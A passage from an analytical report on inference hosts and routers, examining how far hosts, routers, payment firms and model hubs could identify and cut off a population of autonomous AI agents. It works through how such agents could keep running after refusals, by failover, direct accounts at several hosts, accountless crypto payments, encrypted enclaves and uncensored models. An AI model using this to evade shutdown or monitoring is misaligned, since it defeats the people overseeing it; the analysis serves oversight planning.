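One cause is quantization, which hosts can use to save memory by storing parameters less precisely. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each token, and the changes can add up over a long answer. *Rebuilding the “Chain of Trust”*, an announcement from Moonshot's Kimi team, describes tests for hosts that include long mathematics problems, because short tests miss these accumulated changes. Low precision isn't always a fault, though. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, that model uses four bits per parameter by design, so a host that serves it at four bits hasn't reduced its precision.

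Hosts also set different limits on context, the text a model can accept at once. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) treats the limit as a threshold, because a host whose limit is too low can't do the job at any price. The agent in the earlier example resends 50,000 tokens of history at each step. A host with a 32,000-token limit would reject that request, so the agent would have to shorten its history and lose some detail.

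The chat template matters even more to an agent. Developers train a model on conversations in a fixed layout, with markers that show whose turn it is, and the template puts each API request into that layout. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. In a benchmark of about 4,000 requests, the model produced 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with around 1,290 from the same weights on Moonshot's own API.

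The engineer found three faults. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. Empty messages in the history turned into stray code in the prompt. And the parser, the software that extracts tool calls from the model's output, discarded calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format. Correcting the template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. In some of the remaining failures, the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component that vLLM lacked.

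Hosts can also use the wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the software picks each token. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, traced many complaints about poor scores to these settings. It then tested outside hosts and found widespread differences from its own API. However, Moonshot competes with those hosts, and its announcement gives no scores for them.

A host may limit how many requests a customer can send, or update its software without changing the model's name. A service that worked well for an agent last month may therefore be slower or less accurate today.

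### An early test of what hosts serve

Customers can't inspect a host's machines, but they can compare its output with that of the published weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. Models pick tokens at random, so even two identical copies give different answers to the same prompt. The test therefore uses many answers and checks whether the host's differ from the reference answers more than answers from a single source differ from each other.

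The researchers line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they match. They average this count over pairs of reference answers (R), pairs of host answers (H) and mixed pairs (M), and calculate:

D = R + H − 2M

If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, D should be close to zero. Suppose pairs from the same source match at 12 positions on average and mixed pairs at 10. Then D is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. The tester can check whether a gap that large could be chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and counting how often D comes out at least as large.

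With about ten answers per prompt, the test caught a median of 77.4% of the distortions, such as quantization, that the researchers introduced on purpose. In the summer of 2024, they then checked 31 endpoints (each is one host's version of one model) from nine hosts, covering four Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed detectably from Meta's weights at both of the usual precisions. Perplexity's version of one small Llama was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each check cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a host that passed every check. The paper discloses his connection to the company and states that no host saw the results before publication.

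These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't show that a third of hosts were bad substitutes. Outputs with a different distribution can be just as useful, and Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of the difference and the gap in coding accuracy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also cast doubt on the test. The test caught quantization of a smaller model less than 20% of the time, and differences in inference software could produce false results even at a reputable host.

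### What the 2026 studies measured

Li and colleagues studied 29 hosts using data from October to December 2025. The data came from AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures hosts and routes requests to them. Of the 29 hosts, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Most hosts charged close to the developer's own price for popular models, but speeds varied much more. Fewer than 0.3% of responses were slow at some hosts and nearly 5% at others, though the researchers didn't publish the threshold for a slow response.

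Leaving the developer's own API could even lower the price or speed up output. For about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, choosing among hosts cost 37.8% less than the official price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised average output speed by about 90%. However, the researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping, so they have an interest in showing that routing is beneficial. They also didn't check whether the hosts' answers were equally good.

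In *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared hosts of six open-weight models. They sent test questions through a public router, fixed the host for each request and turned off automatic retries at other hosts. The main tests covered 93 combinations of host, model and test, with 150 questions each for mathematics and general knowledge and 100 for coding. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the hosts of each model.

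| Model | Mathematics | General knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94–96% | 85–91% | 91–92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93–95% | 78–80% | 84–85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76–85% | 64–68% | 59–70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56–96% | 78–84% | 63–84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95–97% | 77–84% | 85–89% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 96–97% | 80–81% | not reported |

Most hosts of the same model scored within a few points of each other, and the tests had so few questions that a five-point gap could easily be chance. The main exception was Cloudflare's Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 56% in mathematics and 63% in coding but a nearly normal 78% in general knowledge. DeepInfra's version of the same model cost a sixth as much and scored 96% in mathematics. An agent that tried Cloudflare's version on a few factual questions might not have noticed the problem. The researchers couldn't tell what caused the gap, and the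 router may have contributed.

Price and speed varied more than accuracy. In a set of smaller tests, the largest price gap was for Llama 3.1 8B, where the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. For DeepSeek the ratio was about two. The slowest host took up to 68 times as long as the fastest. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but not consistently more accurate or more available. All the requests came from one location, so some of the delay may have come from the network.

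He and colleagues repeated the measurements after 13 and 43 days. Each time, they looked for the cheapest host that was available at least 90% of the time and scored within five points of the best. That host changed in 4 of 17 comparisons over the first interval and 2 of 18 over the second. The reasons included rate limits, hosts becoming available again, one host dropping out and one fall in quality. In a separate check on nine of the larger tests, the host chosen from the earlier data still met the standard later in all nine. An agent's list of alternative hosts could therefore stay mostly usable for weeks, although the cheapest host might change within a day.

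A third study, *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), had similar results. It compared 78 endpoints from 12 model families and found that accuracy in mathematics and coding differed by up to 12.5 points between endpoints of the same model. For most models, then, an agent refused by one host could probably find another that answers single questions about as well.

### Errors over many steps

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a row, so good answers to single questions are not enough. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ.

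| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 74% |
| 99% | 37% | 5% |

Moving from a host with 99.9% reliability per step to one with 99% would cut the completion rate for a 100-step task from 90% to 37%. The tests by He and colleagues are too small to detect a gap of 0.9 points, and they didn't include tool calls, so two hosts could look identical in their data and still differ greatly for a long-running agent. NVIDIA describes Kimi K2 Thinking as capable of stable tool use over 200 to 300 calls in sequence, and over that many calls even very rare errors matter.

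The formula underestimates the agent's chance of finishing when the agent can recover from failed steps. Suppose it notices each failed step and retries it once. If the two attempts fail independently, a 1% failure rate per step falls to 0.01%, and the agent completes 99% of its 100-step tasks, even at the worse host. It also keeps its files and notes, so it doesn't have to start over after a failed step.

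An agent's program can recover from a failure only if it can detect it. According to the support thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, the host Groq began returning an error when the model tried to call a tool and failed, so that the customer's program could repeat the request. Other failures are harder to detect. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) lists cases in which inference software passed on a tool call as ordinary text, which an agent's program could mistake for a final answer. Li and colleagues found hosts that reported success and then sent an empty reply. Repeating a request also does little good when the cause is systematic, as with the missing marker in Kimi K2's prompts.

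Errors at the new host could also slow a population's growth. In the earlier model, agents pay for new accounts with what they earn. If they are paid only for completed tasks, a fall in the completion rate from 90% to 37% cuts their income per attempt by about 60%. A growing population could then start to shrink even though every agent still has a host.

Slower responses are easier for an agent to tolerate. A study by He and colleagues found that, for the slowest 5% of responses, the cheapest adequate host typically had delays 7.8 times as long as those of the fastest adequate host. If every step slowed down that much, a five-minute task would take 39 minutes. This would frustrate a person waiting for an answer, but an unattended agent could keep working, though it would get less done each day.

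### Why the differences may not stop a move

These differences slow a move to another host but rarely prevent it. Most hosts accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its own API. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that an average of 12.2 supported this format for a given model, compared with 3.6 for Anthropic's format. An agent built for OpenAI's format can therefore use about three times as many hosts without a change to its program as one built for Anthropic's. OpenRouter's documentation shows a single format for tool calls in which the model's name is a field to fill in.

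Developers and hosts are also working to remove the remaining differences. Kimi gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before release, and it plans a public leaderboard of hosts' results. Moonshot corrected Kimi K2's template in the files it publishes with the weights, so any host that downloads the new version gets the correction. These changes help legitimate customers, who want reliable hosts they can switch between, but they also make it easier for an agent refused by one host to move to another.

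He and colleagues showed that software can manage such a move by itself. For 36 hours, their program sent questions to Llama 3.3 70B through 12 possible hosts. It began with an expensive host, tested cheaper ones in the background and gradually shifted its traffic, cutting the price from $1.04 to $0.21 per million tokens. It answered 538 questions with 88.3% accuracy, and the 130 test questions cost about one cent. But these were short questions with known answers, and no host had refused the program. A refused agent might also need a new account, and it would have to judge a new host on work it has no answer key for.

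The studies also cover only hosts that a router or measurement service lists. After one refusal, an agent can choose among several good hosts and avoid the one that gets mathematics wrong. If nearly every host refuses it, the agent has to use one of the few left, which may be slow or unreliable or have a low context limit. The loss from moving is therefore probably small after the first refusal but could be large once few hosts remain.

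## Whether routers concentrate control or make switching easier

If an agent loses one host, a router can switch it to another within a single request, so a refusal by one host matters less. But the agent also depends on its account at the router, so the router's operator can cut it off from every host it offers at once. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether the agent has another way to reach the hosts.

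### How a router chooses a host

According to OpenRouter's documentation, the router by default favours hosts that have had no significant outages in the last 30 seconds. It picks one of the cheapest of these at random, weighting each by the inverse square of its price, and uses the remaining hosts as fallbacks.

In an example from OpenRouter's documentation, host A charges $1 per million tokens, B charges $2 and C charges $3, and B has had a few recent outages. A is nine times as likely as C to get the request, so A gets about 90% of requests and C about 10%. If A fails, the router tries C and then B. If B were stable, the same weighting would give A about 73%, B 18% and C 8%. Other OpenRouter documents also mention measured speed, so the exact weights may have changed.

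Customers can restrict which hosts a router uses by listing hosts to use or skip, setting a maximum price, requiring a certain numerical precision, or excluding hosts that may store data. When a request includes tools, the router considers only hosts that support them, so an agent may have fewer hosts available than a chat program using the same model. Each constraint also removes possible fallbacks. In November 2026, OpenRouter withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints until they pass new checks, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. Customers who require zero retention lost access to all of them.

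A customer can also give the router an ordered list of hosts. OpenRouter tries them in order, then moves on to hosts outside the list unless the customer has turned fallbacks off. Listing one host and turning fallbacks off pins every request to that host. OpenRouter recommends this in its routing guide for customers who must use a particular host for compliance or regional reasons. A pinned agent stops when its host refuses it, at least until somebody changes the setting, which might take a long time if the owner has stopped paying attention to the agent.

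The guide also recommends pinning for customers who bring their own keys. These customers open an account with a host and give the router the key. The router still forwards their requests, but the host bills them directly. *Hugging Face offers serverless inferences by third parties, at no extra cost*, from heise online, describes this arrangement at Hugging Face's earlier service. The host has the customer's account details and can revoke the key without involving the router. If the router closes the customer's account, the customer can still use the key directly with the host.

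### When a host refuses

Suppose host A decides to stop serving an agent that uses the router's default settings.

1. The agent's program sends a request to the router, which picks A.
2. A returns an error instead of an answer.
3. The router treats the error as a failure and sends the same request to C.
4. C answers, and the program receives an ordinary completion.

A refusal by the cheapest host can work like a price rise. If A refuses every request and C keeps answering, the agent's program doesn't have to do anything, but the agent pays C's price, which is three times as high. The step that cost 5.2 cents in the earlier example would cost 15.6 cents, and the agent's credit would last a third as long.

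This sequence assumes that the router counts a refusal on policy grounds as a failure. OpenRouter's description of the default procedure doesn't define failure, so a retry at another host is likely but not certain. The documentation is clearer about switching models. Customers can list several models in order of preference, and by default any error, including a rate limit or a moderation flag, can make the router try the next one. A host's policy refusal can therefore lead to a retry elsewhere if the customer has listed a second model. When the model itself declines a task, no error triggers a retry, because the host has returned a normal completion that contains a refusal.

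A host may want to block the customer rather than a single request. It can do so without knowing the customer's name if OpenRouter's hashed identity for that customer stays the same, but the agent would still reach host C through the router. The default procedure doesn't cover a host that has banned one customer but serves everyone else, so the router might keep trying host A first, slightly delaying each request.

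The host could also report the account through OpenRouter's reporting API. This would probably be more effective than a ban, because OpenRouter can close the account, while the host can only stop serving it. However, the host would have to persuade OpenRouter that the agent was dangerous.

A host's most drastic option is to stop serving the router. Whether one customer's abuse could lead to that depends on the contract between the two companies. Suppliers do sometimes cut off an intermediary, though usually for reasons other than a customer's abuse. The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from the coding service Cursor in November 2026 because it couldn't be sure that Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, would keep to its contract. A host that left OpenRouter would lose all its customers there, and the agent's OpenRouter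 account would stay open.

### When the router closes the account

The sequence is different if OpenRouter closes the agent's account.

1. The agent's program sends its next request with the usual key.
2. The router rejects the key and returns an error without choosing a host.
3. The program tries again and gets the same error. Its fallback settings have no effect, because the router is what applies them.
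4. The agent can't continue until it has another account.

No host has to agree to this decision or know about it. The agent loses every host and fallback model it could reach through that account, and can't use any credit left there.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the agent's other accounts. Suppose ten hosts sell a model, each blocks the agent with probability q = 0.8, and they decide independently. Suppose the router is no better at recognising the agent than any of them and closes the account with probability R = 0.8. An agent that relies on the router alone stops if the router refuses it, or if the router doesn't but all ten hosts do:

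R + (1 − R)q¹⁰ = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.107 ≈ 0.82

An agent with direct accounts at some of the hosts stops only if those hosts block it too. The table assumes that a host recognises the agent whether its requests arrive directly or through a router.

| Where the agent has accounts | Chance that refusals stop it |
|---|---|
| Router only | 82% |
| Router and five of the ten hosts | 28% |
| Router and all ten hosts | 11% |

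A router adds a great deal of control over an agent that has no direct accounts with hosts, but if the agent has an account at every host, it is as likely to be shut off as it would be without the router.

The router may also be better than a host at recognising an agent. It handles every request from an account, so it might detect a population of agents that spreads its work too thinly across hosts for any one of them to notice. Refusing a customer costs the router less than it costs the hosts. Au estimates that OpenRouter keeps roughly 5% of what its users pay, so turning away a customer who spends $1,000 would cost it about $50 in revenue, and the hosts would lose the rest.

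But OpenRouter had about 90 employees in August 2026 and counted more than 10 million developers and companies among its users, so it would have to rely heavily on software and on reports from hosts. Many of its accounts belong to apps, and an agent may run inside one of them. OpenRouter says more than 250,000 apps use its service. Closing an app's account would cut off all of the app's users. The router can block a single user only if the app labels its users or the app's developer helps.

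A router can refuse hosts as well as customers. OpenRouter removed three hosts in November 2026 after Dragos, an industrial security company, found that someone was reading prompts sent through AI hosts and using the passwords and keys in them. OpenRouter could use the same power to make hosts act on warnings about agents, since a host that ignored them would lose the router's business. The case also gives reason to doubt how well a router knows its hosts, because Dragos discovered the problem, and Network Security Magazine dates the earliest breach to mid-July. OpenRouter now plans to check where hosts forward requests by using Dragos's method of planting unique links and credentials in prompts. A listed host may therefore be forwarding some requests to a company the router hasn't approved.

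### Stripe, Hugging Face and Nvidia

Stripe and OpenRouter didn't disclose the price of their deal, and reports differ. Fortune reported more than $7 billion. According to The Next Web's *Stripe seals its OpenRouter deal for a reported $7.5bn or more*, the New York Times reported $7.5 billion and Axios more than $8 billion. When the companies announced the sale in August 2026, OpenRouter expected it to close within weeks, subject to the usual conditions, but neither company appears to have announced that it has closed.

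The purchase matters here because Stripe also takes payments for other AI sellers. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* calls OpenRouter a strategic control point and argues that Stripe will be on both ends of the same transaction, since it already provides payment services to model providers. If OpenRouter closed an account and the customer then opened one directly with a host that also uses Stripe, Stripe could in principle recognise the card and decline the payment, which no router could do alone. Stripe also bought Metronome, a billing software company, in January 2026, so it may have usage records from sellers unconnected to OpenRouter.

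There are several obstacles. Stripe would have to combine information from separate businesses, which its contracts and privacy law might not allow. It also wouldn't recognise a customer who paid with a different card or through another company. And OpenRouter has promised a neutrality that "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company," though this promise covers how it treats models and hosts, so it could still refuse an abusive customer.

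OpenRouter said one reason for the sale was Stripe's skill at managing fraud and abuse, which it expects to become harder problems for AI companies. Fraud systems mainly look for stolen cards and fake accounts, so they might greatly hinder a population of agents that keeps opening new accounts but do very little to stop an agent using its owner's genuine account.

Hanouti and colleagues announced Hugging Face's switch to OpenRouter's router on 16 November 2026. Since the switch, either company can refuse a Hugging Face customer's request to a language model. Hugging Face can withdraw the customer's key, and OpenRouter can decline to forward the request. But OpenRouter can single out one customer only if Hugging Face passes on information that identifies that customer.

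The switch also made the service more reliable, by OpenRouter's own measurements. らぼまる's *Hugging Face、OpenRouterと連携 オープンウェイト運用強化* (2026), a Japanese news summary that quotes the announcement, reports a 46% fall in capacity errors, a 16.9% improvement in the time to the first token and a 16.3% improvement in throughput. It adds that customers' results may vary by setting. Capacity errors happen when a host is too busy, so the fall shows that better routing can keep a program, including an agent, running when individual hosts turn its requests away. It doesn't show how the router handles a deliberate refusal.

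Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale still needs regulators' approval. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Nvidia expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027. It also reports that US Department of Justice officials have asked whether the sale would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI.

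If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the site where hosts find most new open-weight models, along with the accounts of about 18 million users. It could revoke a customer's key, block an account from downloading or remove a model from the site. Hosts that had already copied the weights could keep serving them, so removing a model would do little to stop an agent already running on it. Removal might slow the spread of a model that few companies had downloaded.

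Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting models from every developer and won't require Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* adds that the site is to stay open to all clouds and inference providers. These promises may not protect the site from governments. Nvidia warned in a filing to the US securities regulator that government restrictions could harm the platform, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*.

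If both sales close, a request made with a Hugging Face key will pass through a company owned by Nvidia and another owned by Stripe before it reaches a host. Either company or the host can stop a request on that route, but refusing the customer's account won't close the other routes to the same model.

### Direct accounts, rival routers and routing software

A customer that OpenRouter refuses can still try to buy directly from the hosts. Many customers have ordinary reasons to do so. Isshiki points out that a direct contract may be cheaper for heavy users of a single model, because it avoids the fee on OpenRouter credits. Agent software often supports direct accounts. According to Nous Research's documentation, Hermes Agent, an agent program featured on OpenRouter's home page, lets users choose between OpenRouter, a service called Nous Portal and direct connections to model providers. An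 agent that already has a working account with one of these can change its settings and keep running.

Vercel also runs a router, and tbreak reports that Ramp, Cursor and Databricks have all built or announced their own. Infron AI's *Provider Routing & Selection* describes settings very similar to OpenRouter's, with fallbacks to other hosts on by default. Moving between services is likely to become easier still. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, welcomed Open Responses, a shared specification for model APIs whose launch partners include OpenRouter and Hugging Face. A program written for this specification should need fewer changes when its owner moves to another company that supports it.

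The number of routers can be misleading, though, as Hugging Face's switch showed. Two routers with different owners may still forward requests to the same hosts or use the same payment processor. A second router will help an agent that only OpenRouter has refused, but not one that the hosts themselves refuse.

Customers can run routing software themselves, so failover doesn't depend on OpenRouter or any other router company. LiteLLM spreads requests over several copies of a model, switches to another group of models after a set number of failed attempts, and can apply spending limits. A newer program, OrcaRouter Lite, does similar work and is small enough to run on a laptop, according to *OrcaRouter Launches the Open LLM API Router* (2026), an announcement by its maker, Continuum AI. The program's open-source licence lets anyone copy and change it, so Continuum AI can't switch off a copy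 that somebody else is running.

But routing software doesn't supply inference, so someone who runs LiteLLM still needs an account and a key from every host they use, whereas an OpenRouter customer signs up once. Getting the same coverage directly would take dozens of sign-ups, and each company could refuse. Hosts also know more about customers who buy from them directly, so an agent that is refused by a router and turns to a host instead can be easier to recognise.

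However, an agent can keep running with a handful of accounts rather than dozens. In the earlier calculation, accounts at five hosts cut the chance of stopping it from 82% to 28%. So the effect of a router's refusal depends on how hard it is to open a few direct accounts, and on whether the agent or its owner opened them before the router acted.

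## What hosts know about customers and their prompts

What hosts ask of new customers affects how hard it is to open a few direct accounts and whether a host could recognise the agent later. To recognise it, the host needs to know something about who is paying or what the requests contain.

### Identity and observation

Identity means knowing who pays, whether by a verified company name, a payment card or just an account that stays the same from one request to the next. Observation means knowing what the requests contain. A host can have either without the other. Some hosts store prompts, some process them in readable form and then discard them, and some process them inside hardware that the host can't look into. The table shows what a host could do about a suspected agent in each case.

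| | Stores prompts | Can read prompts but doesn't store them | Can't read prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the customer | Search past prompts; contact or ban the customer | Screen new requests; contact or ban the customer | Study metadata; contact or ban the customer |
| Doesn't know the customer | Search past prompts; block similar requests | Screen and block new requests | Study metadata; block a payment or network address |

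Suppose a company signs OpenRouter's enterprise order form, which sets a minimum yearly spend, and turns on zero data retention. If one of the company's agents breaks into somebody's server, OpenRouter knows whom to call but has no transcript to compare with the complaint. It can ask the company to check its own records, which the company may well have. Knowing who the customer is makes up for much of what OpenRouter can't see, as long as somebody at the company answers.

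If a host logs an anonymous buyer's prompts, it could learn more about the agent from one request than from a sign-up form, because the history that the agent resends may include file names, passwords and the address of the server where its program runs. The host could then alert the company that rents out the server. But the host has no account to close, and if it blocks one request, the next may look like a new customer's.

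Sometimes one firm can read a prompt but only another firm can tell which customer sent it. Venice, a service that advertises privacy, sells access to some models that other companies run. Venice's *Privacy*, part of its developer documentation, describes an "Anonymous" mode in which Venice forwards the prompt to the model's provider without the customer's identity and doesn't store the text itself. To act against one customer, the provider would have to tell Venice which request was suspicious, and Venice would have to match it to an account using its request records.

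### What sign-up requires

Many terms of service require customers to confirm facts that the host may never check. Nebius (2025), a general host, requires an account and treats registration as confirmation that the customer is old enough. Anyone who signs for a company also confirms that they have the authority to do so. Chutes, another seller of open-weight inference, requires users to be adults and to be eligible under sanctions and export laws. OpenRouter raised its minimum age from 13 to 18 on 1 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026), a set of machine-written summaries of changes to OpenRouter's terms. A false statement gives the host a reason to close the account, but the statement alone doesn't tell the host who the customer is. A know-your-customer check would identify the customer, whether the law requires the check or the host chooses to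 do it.

Some services don't require an account. Venice's free chat tier didn't require one, or even an email address, in April 2026, according to Bankless, but it allowed only 25 text prompts a day. The very active agent in the earlier example takes 5,000 steps a day, so it would need a paid plan or the API.

NanoGPT sells API requests to programs that have no account. *Accountless x402 API Payments*, from NanoGPT, describes how a program can send a request to certain API endpoints without a key, receive a price and pay in cryptocurrency before getting its answer. Such a program has no key or account to revoke, which is the usual way to cut off a customer. NanoGPT could still refuse a payment address, a network address or a particular prompt, but none of these identifies a customer as firmly as a verified name. NanoGPT also has customers with keys, who can look up the charge and token count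 for a recent request.

The next table covers seven services. NEAR AI's *Private Chat Terms of Service* govern a chat service that runs on isolated hardware. CloudSigma's *Acceptable Use Policy* applies to a general host, and GMI Cloud resells access to other companies' models. Each date is that of the policy or an archived copy. A dash doesn't mean the service has no policy.

| Service | Sign-up | Records kept by default | Abuse monitoring and suspension |
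|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Google, GitHub or wallet login; minimum age 18 (Sept 2026) | Metadata; prompts only if the customer opts in (Nov 2026) | Screening for child sexual abuse material, planned from Oct 2026; may revoke keys to protect the service (Aug 2026) |
| Venice | None for free chat (April 2026) | Metadata, without prompts or answers (June 2026) | Uses metadata to prevent abuse (June 2026) |
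| NanoGPT | None for some API requests (July 2026) | Charges and token counts for customers with keys (undated) | — |
| NEAR AI | — | Timestamps, usage volumes and network addresses (undated) | Uses these records to prevent abuse (undated) |
| Nebius | Account and minimum age (April 2025) | — | Prohibits illegal uses; may limit request rates (April 2025) |
| CloudSigma | Account (March 2026) | — | May suspend or close an account immediately (March 2026) |
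| GMI Cloud | Account (April 2026) | — | Disclaims monitoring of customers' content (April 2026) |

A host that doesn't monitor prompts can usually still suspend a customer. Atlas Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in a copy from May 2026, lets the company end access without notice for a violation, which an outside complaint could reveal. GMI Cloud's disclaimer limits the company's responsibility for what customers do with other companies' models, but this is weak evidence about how it would respond to a warning. XAI Router's *Terms of Service and Content Review*, by contrast, sets out rules for reviewing content and promises full cooperation with police in cases involving violations of Chinese law.

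### What zero data retention deletes

OpenRouter defines zero data retention (ZDR) as no routine storage of the text of prompts and answers after processing. The host still has the text in memory while it computes an answer, and software can check it then. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that check the text of the company's own ZDR customers this way. OpenAI's staff can't read the text, but when the software finds a risk, the company receives a signal about the type of activity and can use it to decide whether to act against the customer.

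The promise has several exceptions. OpenRouter may keep content that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for a person to review and report. It doesn't count a temporary in-memory cache as storage. Its ZDR setting doesn't cover outside tools such as web search, so a search company may keep an agent's queries even if no host stores its prompts.

Some hosts fall between full logging and ZDR. OpenRouter puts them in a tier called Safety Retention, which allows a host to keep prompts and answers only to prevent abuse, though OpenRouter notes that this can include any request, flagged or not. Since 18 October 2026, Google has required Safety Retention for its models on Vertex, its cloud service for AI, where it may keep only flagged prompts, for up to 90 days. Some open-weight models on Vertex are in the same tier. If an ordinary OpenRouter customer turns on ZDR and changes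 nothing else, the router can still use hosts in this tier. Enterprise accounts exclude them by default.

Hosts keep metadata in every tier. Venice says it may process records that include account or wallet identifiers, key identifiers, timestamps, the model chosen, token counts, billing amounts and network addresses. OpenRouter tells customers that it can't delete their activity logs on request. Its 2025 privacy policy allows it to use personal data to investigate abuse, and to give that data to the authorities when the law requires it or when OpenRouter believes in good faith that somebody's safety depends on it. So a ZDR customer can still be easy to identify, even though nobody can reread what the customer's agent wrote.

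Deletion makes patterns harder to detect. OpenAI says its existing zero-data-retention (ZDR) checks evaluate each interaction separately, which can miss people who probe its safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts. Its other example is an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop.

These checks may work better on agents than on chat users, because an agent's request repeats its history. In the earlier example, checking one request would cover 50,000 tokens of previous work. If a complaint arrives while the agent is still running, the host could learn a lot from the next request without having stored any of the earlier ones. It still couldn't compare the agent with others it served last week, and it would no longer have the text once the agent moved to another host.

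Anthropic and OpenAI, which both develop closed models, have dealt with this problem differently. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers and gave no detection rates.

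A host of open-weight models could copy either approach, but it has less power to impose one. Anyone who wants Mythos 5 has to accept Anthropic's conditions, whereas a customer who dislikes one host's logging can get the same open-weight model from another. A host that keeps prompts for safety reasons may therefore lose business to hosts that don't.

Customers can't easily verify a promise of zero data retention (ZDR). If OpenRouter can't establish a host's policy, it assumes the host stores prompts and trains on them. But OpenRouter also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, which shows how much the label depends on trust.

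### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing uses hardware, rather than a promise, to keep prompts private. The processor runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, and prevents the machine's operator from reading the enclave's memory. NEAR AI, which provides enclaves for Venice, says that in Venice's standard service the owner of the GPU that handles a request can see the text of that conversation but not the customer's identity or history. When the model runs in an enclave, the GPU's owner can't see the text either.

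An enclave alone doesn't hide the prompt from the company that sells the service. Venice says in its technical guide that a request to a TEE model still reaches its API in readable form. Customers who want to keep the text from Venice too can use a separate end-to-end encrypted mode.

1. The customer's program creates a temporary pair of encryption keys and asks for proof that the enclave is genuine, including a random number in the request.
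2. The enclave returns a report, called an attestation, with that number, its own public key and evidence of the hardware and software it is running. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
3. The program checks the report and encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it.
4. Venice forwards the encrypted prompt. The enclave decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer.
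5. The program decrypts the answer.

In this mode, Venice can't screen the prompt, even while handling the request. It can still see the account or wallet, the time, the model and the amount of use. It can also refuse a key that belongs to a suspected agent, despite the encryption. NEAR AI also keeps timestamps, usage volumes and network addresses for its own chat service, partly to prevent abuse.

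Customers who use encryption lose web search, memory and some tool functions, because these need readable text outside the enclave. The loss may not matter for an agent whose own program runs its tools.

Open weights suit this arrangement because anyone can load them into an enclave. AI Productivity counted eleven models in Venice's two enclave modes, all open-weight, and noted that closed models such as Claude can't run in another company's enclave. The strongest privacy protection is therefore available for the models that no developer can withdraw.

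A host could in principle run a safety classifier inside the enclave and let only its warnings out. The attestation would let customers check which classifier was running, and the host would receive a signal much like the one OpenAI describes. But a customer who objected could switch to a host whose enclave has no classifier.

### "Uncensored" services

Sellers use "uncensored" to mean either that someone has retrained the model to decline fewer requests or that the host has removed its filter, a separate program that checks prompts or answers. Removing the filter doesn't stop the model itself from declining requests, and a filter can still block a retrained model's answers.

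Dataconomy (2024) reported that Venice's paying customers could turn off "Safe Venice", a setting that belonged to the service rather than to any one model. Venice has also offered a model called Venice Uncensored, which Bankless lists in the 2026 free tier. Other hosts forbid customers to get around safeguards. CloudSigma's policy, for example, covers safeguards built into either the models or its platform.

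Neither change determines whether the host can close an account. A service may allow almost any text and still ban a customer for using a stolen card or attacking other people's systems. A host with strict filters may leave an account open after blocking hundreds of prompts. Venice reserves the use of metadata for abuse prevention, which doesn't depend on which requests its models refuse.

An uncensored model may also matter less to an agent population than one might expect, because standard models will rent a server, write ordinary code and send an invoice. They could refuse to break into a machine or deceive somebody, and an uncensored model would help with those steps.

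People with legitimate work also have reasons to want fewer refusals. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared five model developers' terms as of November 2025 and found that security researchers, among others, couldn't always tell what was allowed. Investigators at Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when commercial APIs refused their requests during an attack.

### The case for privacy and the case for logs

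Customers can have legitimate reasons to prefer a host that can't read their prompts. A doctor may want help with a patient's record, a lawyer with a client's confidential file, or a journalist with notes that name a source. OpenAI says its customers handle health data, financial records and confidential business plans, and that requirements to retain such content conflict with many organisations' security obligations. NEAR AI's cloud terms define protected health information, which suggests that the company expects questions about medical records.

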